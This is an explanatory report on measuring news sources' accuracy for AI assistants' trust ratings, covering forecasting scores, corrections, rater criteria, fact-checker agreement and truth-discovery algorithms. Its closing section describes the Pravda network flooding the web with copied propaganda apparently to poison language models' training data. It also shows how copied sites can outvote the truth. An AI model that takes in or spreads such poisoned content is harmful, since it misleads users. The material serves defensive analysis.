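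Because squared probabilities are hard to interpret, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, propose the Brier Index, which takes the square root of the average Brier score, subtracts it from 1 and multiplies by 100. Perfect foresight gives 100 and always answering 50% gives 50, but an index of 70 does not mean that 70% of the forecasts were right. They say that the index is also strictly proper, but a reader's comment on their post points out that for a single forecast it is the plain distance between forecast and outcome on another scale, so it rewards exaggerated confidence. The problem nearly disappears over many forecasts, but it is safer to use Brier scores for the rating itself and the index only for display.

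*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* notes that a forecaster can get a good Brier score by separating likely events from unlikely ones while still being overconfident. To check a source for overconfidence, a developer can take all the claims it called 80% likely and see whether about 80% of them came true.

Newspapers rarely print probabilities. Spicer thinks Brier scores are inappropriate for predictions written in ordinary prose, since someone would have to guess what probability the writer had in mind. A developer could use the Brier score for sources that publish percentages and the share of correct predictions for the rest.

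### Adjusting for difficulty

Both scores depend on which claims a source makes. About 71% of the questions that Bosse and colleagues resolved had the answer "no", so a source that always answered "no" would have got that share right without knowing anything about the subjects. Large institutions almost never carried out an announced plan within three months, so a newspaper could build an impressive record just by predicting that every such plan would take longer or never happen.

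If several forecasters answer the same questions, a simple correction removes the advantage of choosing easy ones. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) subtracts the average Brier score on each question from each person's score and divides by the standard deviation.

ForecastBench, a public benchmark of forecasting by people and AI systems, compares forecasters who may have answered different questions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives its formula:

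adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty.

Suppose the county paper forecasts bin collections, which have a difficulty of 0.03, and its average score is 0.04. The Gazette forecasts close council votes, which have a difficulty of 0.24, and its average score is 0.18. The county paper has the better raw score because lower is better. With an average difficulty of 0.135, the adjusted scores are 0.145 for the county paper and 0.075 for the Gazette, so the Gazette ranks higher after adjustment.

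For questions traded on prediction markets, where the price of a bet works as a probability, ForecastBench measures difficulty by the market price's Brier score. A source that copies the price therefore gets zero before the average is added back, so it earns no credit for repeating the consensus. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had done significantly worse than the price they were shown, and none had demonstrably beaten it. The price must date from before the source published its forecast. Otherwise, if a prominent paper's forecast moves the market, its correct forecasts will look easy.

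In simulations by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, the adjusted ranking correlated at 0.91 with forecasters' true skill, compared with 0.64 for the ordinary Brier score. But Dominus found that the adjustment overcorrects. When a question was one unit harder for the market, the average forecaster's Brier score rose by only about two-thirds of a unit, so subtracting the full difficulty favours those who answer hard questions. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasting and so has a stake in the comparison, reasonably objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that comparisons between forecasters who answered different questions rely on extrapolation.

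ForecastBench also shows how a rating can change when the source hasn't. A panel of highly accurate forecasters made its only forecasts in July 2024. According to Dominus, the panel's published index fell by 4.7 points over four months in 2026 because the average difficulty of the question pool had risen. A developer who wants an anchor should store the difference between each score and the question's difficulty, and leave out the pool's average difficulty, which changes over time.

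Factual claims usually have no market price, but other outlets' error rate on similar claims could serve the same purpose. For example, court cases might turn out to be harder to report accurately than bin collection days.

### Short records and separate topics

A source with ten correct claims out of ten has a perfect record, but one that is right 90% of the time would manage that about 35% of the time by luck. Shrinkage deals with this by pulling short records towards a starting estimate, called a prior. For true-or-false claims, the usual choice is a Beta(a, b) prior, which acts like an imaginary record of a correct claims and b wrong ones. After k correct claims out of n, the estimated accuracy is

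(a + k)/(a + b + n).

A Beta(18, 2) prior starts every source at 0.9 and carries the same weight as 20 checked claims. A new source with 10 of 10 correct gets 28/30, or 0.933. An established source with 950 of 1,000 correct gets 968/1,020, or 0.949, and ranks higher despite its 50 errors. The new source may be better, but ten claims are too few to show it. Bosse and colleagues' error rate comes from the same formula with a Beta(1, 1) prior, which turns 4 errors in 100 into 5/102, or 4.9%.

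Splitting a source's record by topic leaves fewer checked claims for each topic. Forethought wants users to be able to see that someone is reliable on one topic and overpromises on another. This would help with a newspaper whose court reporting is careful but whose sports coverage is too optimistic, though the sports desk might have only 25 checked claims. The developer can adjust each topic's score towards the newspaper's overall accuracy. If that accuracy is 95% and the prior counts as 20 claims, a sports desk with 20 of 25 correct scores 39/45, or 0.87, instead of 0.80.

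If the developer then combines the topic scores into one number, the weights should stay fixed. Suppose the Gazette is 98% accurate on council news and 88% accurate on sport. With weights of 70% and 30%, it scores 95%. If the weights are instead based on the assistant's citations, and the assistant starts citing the Gazette mainly for football, they might become 40% and 60%. The score would then drop to 92%, even though the Gazette's accuracy on each topic is unchanged.

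The prior can also make scores depend on exposure. Suppose a developer assumes that popular papers are better and starts them at Beta(19, 1), but starts obscure ones at Beta(16, 4). If each paper gets 10 of 10 claims right, the popular one scores 0.967 and the obscure one 0.867. If each gets 950 of 1,000 right, they score 0.950 and 0.947. The popularity bonus is almost gone after a thousand checked claims, but many small outlets would never have that many.

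Suppose the developer sets the prior's average equal to lay trust, which in the strong loop rises by 0.9 points for each point of rating. With 10 checked claims and a prior worth 20 claims, the prior makes up two-thirds of the record, so h, the record's response to exposure, is 0.6. If lay trust and the record have equal weights, a one-point push then grows to 4 points, compared with 1.8 if h were zero. With 1,000 checked claims, h is only about 0.02.

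Giving all local papers the same prior would avoid this, but it would discard useful information if popular sources really were more accurate.

### Fame and accuracy

The best-known evidence on whether popular sources are more accurate is discouraging. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 284 experts for forecasts over about 20 years and published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Journal of Accountancy gives the total as 82,361 questions. According to Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, the experts did better than undergraduates but barely beat a rule that gave each of three possible outcomes an equal chance.

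The experts whom the media sought out did worse than their colleagues. Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't* quotes a review of Tetlock's book which says that more renowned and self-confident experts were less accurate. Tetlock attributed this to famous experts making more overblown forecasts. In an interview for Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he said that experts who want media attention should not be diffident. If the media favor confident experts, attention would be a poor guide to accuracy even if fame did not affect an expert's judgment.

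CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) overstates the role of fame by calling it the one consistent difference between better and worse experts. Tetlock's book gives more weight to how experts think, and finds that those who apply one big idea to everything forecast worse than those who draw on many. Tetlock studied individual experts, so his results do not show that famous newspapers are less accurate than obscure ones. In Pennycook and Rand's surveys, mainstream outlets were rated far more trustworthy than fake news sites.

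*Finfluencers* (Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues, 2023) provides more recent evidence, from people who give investment advice on social media. It used tweets from a stock-picking platform and classed 28% of these influencers as skilled, with advice that beat the market by 2.6% a month. Another 16% had no skill. The remaining 56% gave advice with abnormal returns of −2.3% a month, and they had more followers than the skilled ones. A later version of the paper adds that the influencers without skill were more engaging and posted excessively optimistic tweets.

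Popularity and skill can also go together. *The Impact of Finfluencers on Retail Investment* used records of real investment decisions in four Nordic countries and found that investors tended to follow influencers with high returns for the risk they took. The platform rated influencers on that measure, according to NUS IREUS's *The rise of finfluencers and social implications*. Followers there could consult a performance record, which may be why they chose better, although the two platforms also differed in other ways.

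Track records have also improved forecasts directly. In the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament team that Tetlock helped to lead, the most accurate method of combining forecasts gave more weight to people with good records, according to *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision*. The method also gave more weight to people who updated often, and it moved the combined forecast closer to 0 or 1, so its accuracy cannot be attributed to track records alone.

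## What corrections and fact-check verdicts measure

Checking hundreds of claims from every newspaper is a lot of work, so a developer may prefer to use existing material. Newspapers print corrections, fact-checkers publish verdicts, and rating firms turn both into scores. But nobody gathered this material to find out how often a source is right, and it partly measures other things.

### Errors and the willingness to admit them

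The number of corrections a newspaper prints depends on how many errors it makes and on how many of them it learns about and admits:

corrections = statements × error rate × share of errors corrected.

Suppose the Gazette and the county paper each print 1,000 checkable statements a month. The Gazette gets 50 wrong and corrects 40% of them, which makes 20 corrections. The county paper gets 100 wrong and corrects 5%, which makes five. A rating that subtracted points for corrections would rank the county paper higher, even though it makes twice as many errors. Adding points instead would rank these two papers correctly, but it would also reward a paper for making more errors and correcting them.

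Scott Maier, a journalism researcher at the University of Oregon, has measured both errors and corrections at American newspapers. For a study published in 2005, he sent 4,800 stories from 14 papers to people named in them and asked what was wrong. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) reports that 68% replied and found factual errors in 48% of the stories. The share ranged from 42% at the best paper to 57% at the worst. Including subjective errors, such as correct facts presented misleadingly, raises the overall figure to 61%, according to Porlezza and Russ-Mohl.

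These figures are less alarming than they look because a story contains many statements. If every story had 20 statements and 97% of statements were correct, about 46% of stories would still contain an error.

Maier's 2007 paper examined how newspapers handled their errors. Slate reports that people named in stories from ten newspapers found 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories. The newspapers corrected 23 of those stories, or less than 2%, and none corrected more than 4.2% of its flawed stories. They printed four corrections for the 130 people who said they had asked for one. Most of the errors were minor, such as a wrong age or job title.

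Many errors are never reported to the newsroom. In an earlier study of the News & Observer, Maier surveyed 262 people who had found mistakes in stories that used them as sources. Only 1% had told the paper, according to WNYC Studios' *Newspaper Errors*.

Newspapers seem to differ more in how they handle errors than in how many they make. In the 2005 study, the worst paper's error rate was about 1.4 times the best paper's. In the 2007 study, the paper that corrected most did so at more than twice the average rate. Chance explains some of that gap, because only 23 stories were corrected. Still, ranking papers by number of corrections could easily amount to ranking them by how they treat complaints.

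Maier's method relies on the people in the stories being right, and they may not be. Porlezza and colleagues cite research in which reporters often insisted that the disputed stories were accurate, and in which people were less critical of reporters they knew. The most common complaint in the 2005 study was misquotation, which is hard to settle without a recording. Comparing stories with official records would avoid relying on the people in them, but much of what newspapers print has no official record.

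Exposure can change the number of corrections too. The New York Times printed about one correction a day in 1982 and nine a day in 2004. Slate argues that the increase probably reflects the paper's efforts to invite complaints by email and a free phone line. If an AI assistant's citations bring the Gazette readers who report more mistakes, it might make the same 50 errors a month but correct 30 of them instead of 20. Any rating based on the number of corrections would then rise or fall, depending on whether corrections earn or lose points.

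Brautović, Grkeš Tošović and John (2026), in *Beyond compliance*, examined 62 European fact-checking organisations and found that 30.6% had published no corrections between January 2024 and October 2025. The median organisation published fewer than one correction per 100 fact-checks. They say their figures measure how open organisations are about their errors, not how many errors they make.

Willingness to correct errors is easier to measure when someone else has already identified them. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) examined 845 problematic citations of retracted scientific papers. Wikipedia editors had removed 54.9% of the citations, added a note about the retraction to 12.2%, and left 32.9% unchanged. This is a much better correction rate than the newspapers', but a published retraction is also much easier to spot than a misquotation.

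Newspapers can also fix errors without saying so. *NewsEdits* (2022) collected 4.6 million versions of 1.2 million articles from 22 outlets, and the median article had two updates. Many updates only add news, so the number of updates does not measure the number of errors. But a checker with saved versions could see that the Gazette had changed seven votes to six without printing a notice.

A developer can separate a newspaper's error rate from the share of its errors that it corrects by checking a sample of its statements and then looking for corrections to the wrong ones. Suppose checkers find that 25 of 500 statements in the Gazette are wrong, and that the paper had corrected ten of them. Its error rate is 5%, with a standard error of about 1 percentage point, and its share of corrected errors is 40%, with a standard error of about 10 points. The error rate belongs in the accuracy record.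 The share corrected is worth keeping as a separate number because readers can use it to judge whether errors in an old story are likely to have been corrected.

### How existing raters score sources

The table sorts NewsGuard's nine criteria by what they mainly measure, though some could fit under more than one heading.

| NewsGuard criterion | Points | Mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids publishing false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 | Accuracy |
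| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 | Procedure |
| Has effective practices for correcting errors | 12.5 | Procedure |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 | Procedure |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 | Accuracy |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 | Disclosure |
| Labels advertising | 7.5 | Disclosure |
| Reveals who is in charge and any conflicts of interest | 5 | Disclosure |
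| Names content creators and gives contact or biographical details | 5 | Disclosure |

By this sorting, accuracy gets 32 points, procedure 43 and disclosure 25. The 22-point criterion works well for finding sites that make things up, but it hardly distinguishes one ordinary newspaper from another. Spotlight PA's *Pennsylvania News Integrity Report* found that 99.38% of the Pennsylvania outlets it analysed passed it, while 70% passed the test for responsible reporting. The Gazette and the county paper would probably both get the full 22 points, even if one made twice as many errors as the other.

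NewsGuard usually requires an outlet to publish one correction a year. That is reasonable for a newspaper, since one that gets 5% of its statements wrong has less than a 1% chance of making no errors in 100 statements. The requirement is harder on a small, careful outlet. If it publishes 20 checkable statements a year and gets 2% of them wrong, it has about a 67% chance of making no errors that year, in which case it could lose 12.5 points because it had nothing to correct.

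A site can also change its procedures faster than its accuracy. In a 2018 interview with ProMarket, NewsGuard co-founder Gordon Crovitz said that some sites offered to improve their corrections policy as soon as an analyst called. A better policy may eventually reduce errors, but the site's score rises before that happens. His co-founder Steven Brill defended rating whole sites as more practical than checking every article, but admitted that it misses a false story in a generally reliable paper. His example was Judith Miller's reporting in the New York Times that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction.

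Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates the political bias and reliability of news sources, uses fact-check verdicts more directly. Its *Methodology* scores each source's factual reporting from 0 to 10, where 0 is best. Failed fact-checks make up 40% of the score, sourcing 25%, transparency 25%, and one-sidedness 10%. In the fact-check part, a source gets one point for each failed check or confirmed case of misinformation, up to ten. The site looks back five years and relies mainly on fact-checks by members of the International Fact-Checking Network, rarely doing its own.

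This is a count of failures rather than an error rate, so three failed checks count the same whether an outlet published 500 stories in five years or 100,000. The site also ignores errors the outlet has corrected. If fact-checkers catch five errors at each of the two Tarnbrook papers, and the Gazette corrects four while the county paper corrects none, the Gazette gets one point and the county paper gets five. Rewarding corrections is sensible, but a developer can't tell from the result how often either paper was wrong.

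The weights can also produce odd rankings. Ten failed checks add only 4 points to the overall score, so an outlet with perfect marks elsewhere would still be rated "Mostly Factual". An outlet with no failed checks but a 9 for both sourcing and transparency would score 4.5, which is "Mixed". The first case is unlikely, since an outlet that fails ten fact-checks probably has poor sourcing too.

Media Bias/Fact Check's separate credibility rating directly counts a source's traffic. A source gets up to 4 points for factual reporting, up to 3 for lack of bias, up to 2 for traffic, and 1 more if it is at least ten years old. A new local site with a "High" factual rating and a slight political lean gets 5 points, which is medium credibility. If it grows past 250,000 page views a month, it gets a sixth point and moves up to high credibility. An AI assistant that sends the site enough visitors could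 therefore raise the site's rating even if its reporting stays the same. A developer anchoring trust ratings to accuracy could use the fact-check findings but should leave out this credibility rating.

### How far fact-checkers agree

Two comparisons of fact-checkers reached very different conclusions about how much they agree. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker. The two rarely checked the same statement, and when they did, they agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths but much less on statements in the middle of the scale, such as "Half True" or "Mostly False". *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee et al., 2023) found 749 claims that both PolitiFact and Snopes had checked. After adjusting for minor differences in the ratings, it found only one pair of conflicting verdicts.

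The choice of claims probably explains some of the difference. Politicians often say things that are technically correct but misleading, and fact-checkers can reasonably disagree about those. Snopes checks many viral rumours, and fact-checkers are likely to agree about something like a fabricated quotation. In both studies, agreement on the overlapping claims may also be a poor predictor of how often fact-checkers would agree on the many claims that only one organisation checked.

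How researchers treat the middle categories can matter just as much. Suppose two fact-checkers rate the same 100 claims on a five-step scale from false to true. They give identical ratings to 60, differ by one step on 30, differ by two or three steps on 8, and give opposite ratings to 2. A researcher could report 60% agreement by requiring identical ratings, 90% by allowing a difference of one step, or 98% by counting only opposite ratings as conflicts.

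Later work avoids the problem of overlap by giving every fact-checker the same claims. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, cite a study by Renault and colleagues in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 social media posts and agreed 59.3% of the time. Users had asked an AI system to check these posts, so the posts may have been harder to rate than average.

People disagree about middle categories even when they don't have to investigate the claims themselves. Wack and Warren had two people read 100 replies from Grok, the AI assistant on X, and record whether Grok had called a post true or false, given a mixed verdict or declined to judge. The two readers agreed on 84% of all the replies and on 99% of the 72 that both marked as true or false. Nearly all the disagreements were about whether a reply counted as mixed.

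Verdicts also depend on how fact-checkers define "false". Under Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use*, a genuine photo of an undamaged town counts as false if it was taken before a disaster but someone presents it as taken afterward. A checker asked only whether the photo was genuine would say yes.

Some agreement is also due to chance. Wack and Warren, citing Lee and colleagues, say that only 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of Snopes' had a verdict of true or mostly true. If two checkers gave out verdicts at random in those proportions, they would still agree on about 66% of claims about whether each was at least mostly true. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which is

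(observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The 84% agreement between Wack and Warren's readers gives a kappa of 0.76. If they would have agreed 66% of the time by chance, the same 84% would give a kappa of only about 0.52.

A developer also has to decide how to score middle verdicts. Suppose the Gazette has 20 checked claims, of which 12 are true, 5 half true and 3 false. It scores 60% if half-true claims count as wrong, 72.5% if they count as half right, and 85% if they count as right. The choice of rule alone can change the Gazette's score by 25 points, so the developer should choose the rule before seeing which sources benefit.

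The shortage of true verdicts is harder to fix with a formula. Fact-checkers mostly choose claims that look doubtful, so they record few of the ordinary correct statements needed to calculate an error rate. X's Community Notes has the same gap, because it displays notes that call a post misleading but not notes that confirm one. Wack and Warren found that contributors had still written 2,981 confirming notes on posts that users had asked Grok about. When Grok gave a verdict of true or false, it rated 51.4% of the posts true, which suggests that people often doubt correct claims.

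### Agreement between whole sets of ratings

Ratings of outlets agree with each other more than verdicts on individual claims do. Lin and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared six sets of expert ratings and found that they generally correlated highly. They combined the sets into one list of 11,520 websites, using a statistical method to fill in missing ratings. This is good evidence that experts agree on which sites are better. High correlations are easier to get, though, when a list runs from respected newspapers to hoax sites, as it also did in Pennycook and Rand's survey.

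Raters can also agree because they use the same information. If two firms lower an outlet's score because of the same mistaken fact-check, they will agree and both be wrong. Raters may also agree about something other than accuracy. NewsGuard gives 25 of its 100 points for disclosure, and Media Bias/Fact Check bases 25% of its factual score on transparency, so both will rate a site lower if it hides its owners.

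Agreement between two raters can be misleading because shared errors increase it without making either rater more accurate. Suppose outlets' true accuracy has a variance of 4, and each rater's score is that accuracy plus errors with a variance of 6. If the two raters' errors are unrelated, their scores correlate at 4/10 = 0.4. If the raters share errors with a variance of 4, and their separate errors have a variance of 2, their scores correlate at (4 + 4)/10 = 0.8. In both cases, each rater's scores correlate with true accuracy at about 0.63.

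A developer who averages several ratings should therefore check what evidence each one is based on, because ratings that use the same fact-checks largely duplicate each other.

### Where the verdicts come from

An AI system needs verdicts in a form that software can read. ClaimReview is a set of tags that fact-checkers add to their web pages to identify the claim, who made it and the verdict. Google Search used to display verdicts from pages with these tags. In June 2025 Google announced that it was phasing this out, although it kept its separate Fact Check Explorer. Fact-checkers can still use the tags, but they now have less reason to add them.

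If fewer fact-checkers tag their pages, an automatic count of an outlet's failed fact-checks will fall even if the outlet is no more accurate. For example, if half the fact-checkers stopped tagging, the software might find eight failed checks in one period and only four in the next, and the outlet would seem to have improved. The developer could avoid this by recording the total number of checks the software finds and treating a missing verdict as unknown instead of as a pass.

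Commercial data can fill part of the gap. NewsGuard says it covers more than 35,000 sources and that leading AI companies use its data. A developer using this data would depend on one firm's judgments and on that firm staying in business.

Stored verdicts can go out of date too. In the sample of 299 corrections that Brautović and colleagues examined closely, 18.7% changed the fact-check's verdict or the basis for it. If that share holds for all 490 corrections they counted, European fact-checkers made about 90 such changes in less than two years. Software that copies a verdict once and never checks it again will miss these changes. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) similarly found that at least 7% of 1,764 officially corrected errors in EU law were still on web pages, mostly outside the EU's own sites.

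Raters have also come under political and legal pressure. In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called US fact-checkers "too politically biased", as *Spotting the harmful needles in the haystack* recounts, and Meta ended its US fact-checking programme. The US Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from NewsGuard in 2025, and NewsGuard sued the agency in February 2026.

Complaints have come from the left as well. In 2018 the progressive site ThinkProgress accused Facebook of letting The Weekly Standard, a conservative magazine, censor one of its stories by rating it false. According to ProMarket, a rating of "false" cut a story's future traffic by 80%. Outlets therefore have good reason to fight a verdict, and large ones can better afford lawyers. A rater might become more lenient towards prominent outlets as a result, and exposure would then affect the accuracy record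 even if every fact-checker ignored popularity. Keeping the evidence behind each verdict would at least let another rater check whether this had happened.

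## Estimating accuracy from agreement between sources

Fact-checkers examine only a small share of what newspapers and websites publish. Computer scientists have developed a way to rate sources without fact-checkers, called truth discovery. A program compares what many sources state about the same facts, and estimates both which statements are true and how often each source is right. Each estimate depends on the other, since a source is rated as accurate when its statements are probably true, and accurate sources make a statement more likely to be rated as true. The program can start from a guess and improve it in rounds.

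The best-known case is Knowledge-Based Trust, a 2015 proposal by Dong and colleagues at Google to rate websites by the accuracy of their facts instead of by their links. A developer who anchored trust ratings to it would not have to wait for fact-checkers or ask readers for their opinions. But sources can also agree because they copied each other, and a claim that AI systems show to many people may well be copied more often.

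### The two steps

The method assumes that each fact has one true value and n false ones. A source with accuracy A states the true value with probability A, and each particular false value with probability (1 − A)/n. Suppose two sources that don't copy each other each have an accuracy of 0.8, and a fact has four false values. Both sources state the true value 64% of the time and the same false value only 1% of the time, so when they agree, they are almost certainly right.

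Bayes' rule turns this into a weight for each source:

weight = nA/(1 − A).

A source with an accuracy of 0.8 gets a weight of 16 when n is 4. The score of a value is the product of the weights of all the sources that state it, and a value that no source states scores 1. The program then alternates between two steps:

1. It calculates the probability that each value is true, which is the value's score divided by the total score of all possible values for that fact.
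2. It sets each source's accuracy to the average probability of the values that the source states.

It repeats the steps until the numbers settle. Dong and colleagues normally started every site at 0.8.

Here is an invented example with the Gazette, the county paper and a local blog. Every answer is a weekday from Monday to Friday, so each question has one right answer and four wrong ones.

| Question | Gazette | County paper | Blog |
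|---|---|---|---|
| Bin collection | Tuesday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
| Street market | Friday | Friday | Thursday |
| Late library opening | Monday | Thursday | Monday |
| Council meeting | Wednesday | Tuesday | Thursday |

In the first round, every source has a weight of 16. Two sources say the bins go out on Tuesday, so Tuesday scores 16 × 16 = 256. Wednesday scores 16, and the three other days score 1 each. The scores total 275, so Tuesday has a probability of 0.93 and Wednesday 0.06. The market and library questions also split the sources two to one, so their probabilities are the same. The three answers about the council meeting tie at 0.32 each.

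The Gazette was in the majority three times, so its accuracy becomes (0.93 + 0.93 + 0.93 + 0.32)/4 = 0.78. The county paper's falls to 0.56 and the blog's to 0.34.

These figures give the sources weights of about 14, 5.1 and 2.1 in the second round. Wednesday now has a probability of 0.60 for the council meeting, which breaks the tie. The probability of Monday for the library drops from 0.93 to 0.78, because one of the two sources reporting Monday is the blog. The accuracies become 0.81 for the Gazette, 0.56 for the county paper and 0.23 for the blog.

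Nobody has checked the answer with the council. Wednesday is the leading answer only because the Gazette agreed with other sources on other questions, and four questions are far too few to rate a real newspaper.

### Errors in reading the pages

Before a program can compare facts, it has to extract them from web pages. Google used 16 extraction programs, which turned sentences into short statements such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". The programs made many mistakes. One might look for the phrase "the president of" and infer a person's nationality from the next word, which gives the wrong answer if the person is president of a company. Earlier work by the same group had found that extraction errors were far more common than errors on the pages themselves.

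Dong and colleagues illustrate the problem with eight web pages and five extraction programs. Four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan, and two do not mention it. But the programs extracted "USA" 12 times and "Kenya" 12 times, so the two look equally likely by a simple count. Because one program misread a page that correctly said "USA", the count would also lower that page's rating.

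They estimated separately whether each page contained the statement. Three of the programs mostly agreed, so the model gave them more weight and treated most of the extra "Kenya" readings as errors. With four pages stating "USA" and two stating "Kenya", the probability of "USA" was 0.995. A developer who used a language model to extract the Gazette's claims would need a similar check, or the Gazette's rating could fall because of the language model's errors.

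### What Google found

Dong and colleagues applied the method to 2.8 billion facts extracted from more than two billion pages. Most pages contained too few facts to judge, and 74% of web addresses contributed fewer than five. They could estimate the accuracy of about 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites.

The test of these estimates used Freebase, a database of facts that Google has since closed. An extracted fact counted as true if Freebase contained it, and as false if Freebase gave a different answer or the fact was impossible, such as an athlete weighing more than 1,000 pounds. Separating the two kinds of error cut the method's Brier score from 0.131 to 0.105. That is still a poor score, because only 11.5% of the test facts were true, and giving every fact an 11.5% chance would have scored about 0.10. However, the method was much better than chance at ranking true facts above false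 ones.

The comparison with PageRank was more encouraging. Across 2,000 randomly chosen websites, accuracy scores were almost unrelated to PageRank. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, and all 15 were in the bottom half by accuracy. The researchers also checked by hand 100 sites with accuracy scores above 0.9. They judged 85 trustworthy, and only 20 of those had a PageRank above 0.5. Most of the other 15 contained only trivial facts, such as that the films on a Hindi film site were in Hindi.

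So the score could identify accurate sites that few others linked to. This does not make it a good anchor, because the test compared different sites at one time rather than the same site before and after it became more prominent.

### When copies look like confirmation

The formulas treat every source as independent. Suppose people ask an AI assistant which days five weekly events in Tarnbrook are held, and it gets three right and two wrong. Three websites copy all five answers into their local guides. The Gazette and the county paper have all five right.

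For each wrong answer, the false day scores 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096, and the true day, which only the two newspapers state, scores 256. The method therefore gives the false day a probability of 0.94. After one round, it estimates the websites' accuracy at 0.98 and the newspapers' at 0.62. After two rounds, the estimates are 1.00 and 0.60. The newspapers are actually right 100% of the time and the websites 60%, so the method has swapped their ratings. If the assistant uses these ratings to choose its sources, it will start citing the websites that copied its mistakes.

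Copying can raise a rating even if the assistant makes no errors. Suppose the Gazette and the county paper disagree about a date and no other source mentions it. Each date has a probability of 0.46. The assistant then starts citing the Gazette, and one website copies the Gazette's date. The probability of that date rises to 0.93, which raises the Gazette's estimated accuracy even though its reporters have done nothing new. The value of h would be above zero in the earlier formula for the loop gain.

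Dong and colleagues knew about this weakness. They listed websites that copy data from other websites as a problem for future work, because nobody could detect copying across billions of pages.

### Detecting copies

In *Data Fusion*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015) explain a copy-detection technique for smaller collections that they first published in 2009. Two sources may agree on correct facts without copying, but independent sources rarely make the same mistakes, so shared mistakes are strong evidence of copying.

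Suppose a copier takes 80% of its facts from another source, both sources have an accuracy of 0.8, and each fact has four possible wrong answers, as before. The two would make the same mistake on about 16% of facts, compared with 1% if they were independent. Each shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by about 16, each shared correct answer multiplies them by 1.2, and each disagreement cuts them to a fifth. Any two of the three Tarnbrook websites share three correct answers and two mistakes, which together multiply the odds by about 450.

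That figure depends on knowing which answers are wrong. If the program counts votes before it looks for copying, it will accept the two false days as true. The websites will then seem to share five correct answers, and the odds will rise by a factor of only 2.5. The technique therefore looks for copying from the first round and allows that any shared answer may be false.

The program then reduces the copiers' votes but does not discard them, since a copier may add some facts of its own. If the three Tarnbrook websites count as one source, the true days win by 256 to 16, and the estimated accuracies after one round are 0.97 for the newspapers and 0.62 for the websites.

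The three researchers tested the technique on lists of book authors from 877 online bookstores and checked the results against the covers of 100 books. Simple voting got 71% of the books right. Weighting the bookstores by estimated accuracy raised this to 79%, allowing for copying instead raised it to 83%, and doing both raised it to 87%. The bookstores that others copied most were large but not especially reliable, and a vote among the ten most copied got only 58% right.

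The method was better at choosing between answers than at measuring accuracy. The 46 bookstores the researchers could check directly were right 54% of the time on average, but the best version of the method estimated 61%. A developer could use such estimates to rank sources, but not as true accuracy rates.

Copy detection also needs enough shared facts. Of about 385,000 pairs of bookstores, only 2,916 had at least ten books in common. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that detection works poorly when a site copies from a good source, because there are few shared mistakes. Several sites may also copy from a source that is missing from the data. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) suggests that a site may be copying part of its content if its accuracy on the facts it shares with another source differs sharply from its accuracy on the rest.

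### Starting from facts that someone has checked

Another defence, called seeding, is to give the program some reliable facts at the start. In one version of Knowledge-Based Trust, each site's starting accuracy depended on how many of its facts agreed with Freebase. This cut the Brier score from 0.105 to 0.054, a much bigger improvement than separating extraction errors had made. But the test answers also came from Freebase, so seeding may help less with facts that no database covers.

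In the Tarnbrook example, suppose earlier checks give the two newspapers a starting accuracy of 0.95 and the three websites 0.6. Each newspaper then has a weight of 76, and each website has a weight of 6. The true day scores 76 × 76 = 5,776 and the false day scores 6 × 6 × 6 = 216, so the program picks the true day even if it does not detect the copying. With five copying websites, the false day scores 7,776 and the program picks it instead. Seeding increases the number of copies needed to outvote the truth, but publishing five copies takes little effort.

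Seeding sets only the starting point, so later rounds can move a rating away from it. A developer who wants an anchor could instead keep the checked verdicts fixed in every round and use agreement only for the remaining facts. Copying would then not affect the part of the rating that comes from the checked verdicts.

### Source reliability in retrieval systems

Recent work has moved from rating the whole web to choosing documents for a language model to read. *MultiRAG* (2025) is meant to reduce made-up answers when a system draws on several sources, and *ReliableRAG* (2026) is meant to protect such systems from misinformation. Both cite research on truth discovery.

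A simpler approach is to give each type of source a fixed reliability number instead of measuring agreement. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested their numbers on 120 health documents, and the share of suitable results in the top five (precision) rose from 0.48 to 0.72. The test assumed that labels would identify the unreliable sources, but a site posing as a newspaper would try to avoid such a label. Copying cannot change a fixed number, but giving every local paper the same number would not help a developer choose between the Gazette and the county paper.

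### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a real case of very large-scale copying. In February 2024 the French government agency VIGINUM exposed more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda in several languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) says that the network published over 3.6 million articles that year, apparently more to get them into language models' training data than to reach human readers. TildeOpen's developers remove the network's sites from the model's training data.

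NewsGuard found that the network publishes nothing original, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). It republishes material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and others. The German broadcaster NDR analysed the German edition and found that 80% of its sources were Telegram channels, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

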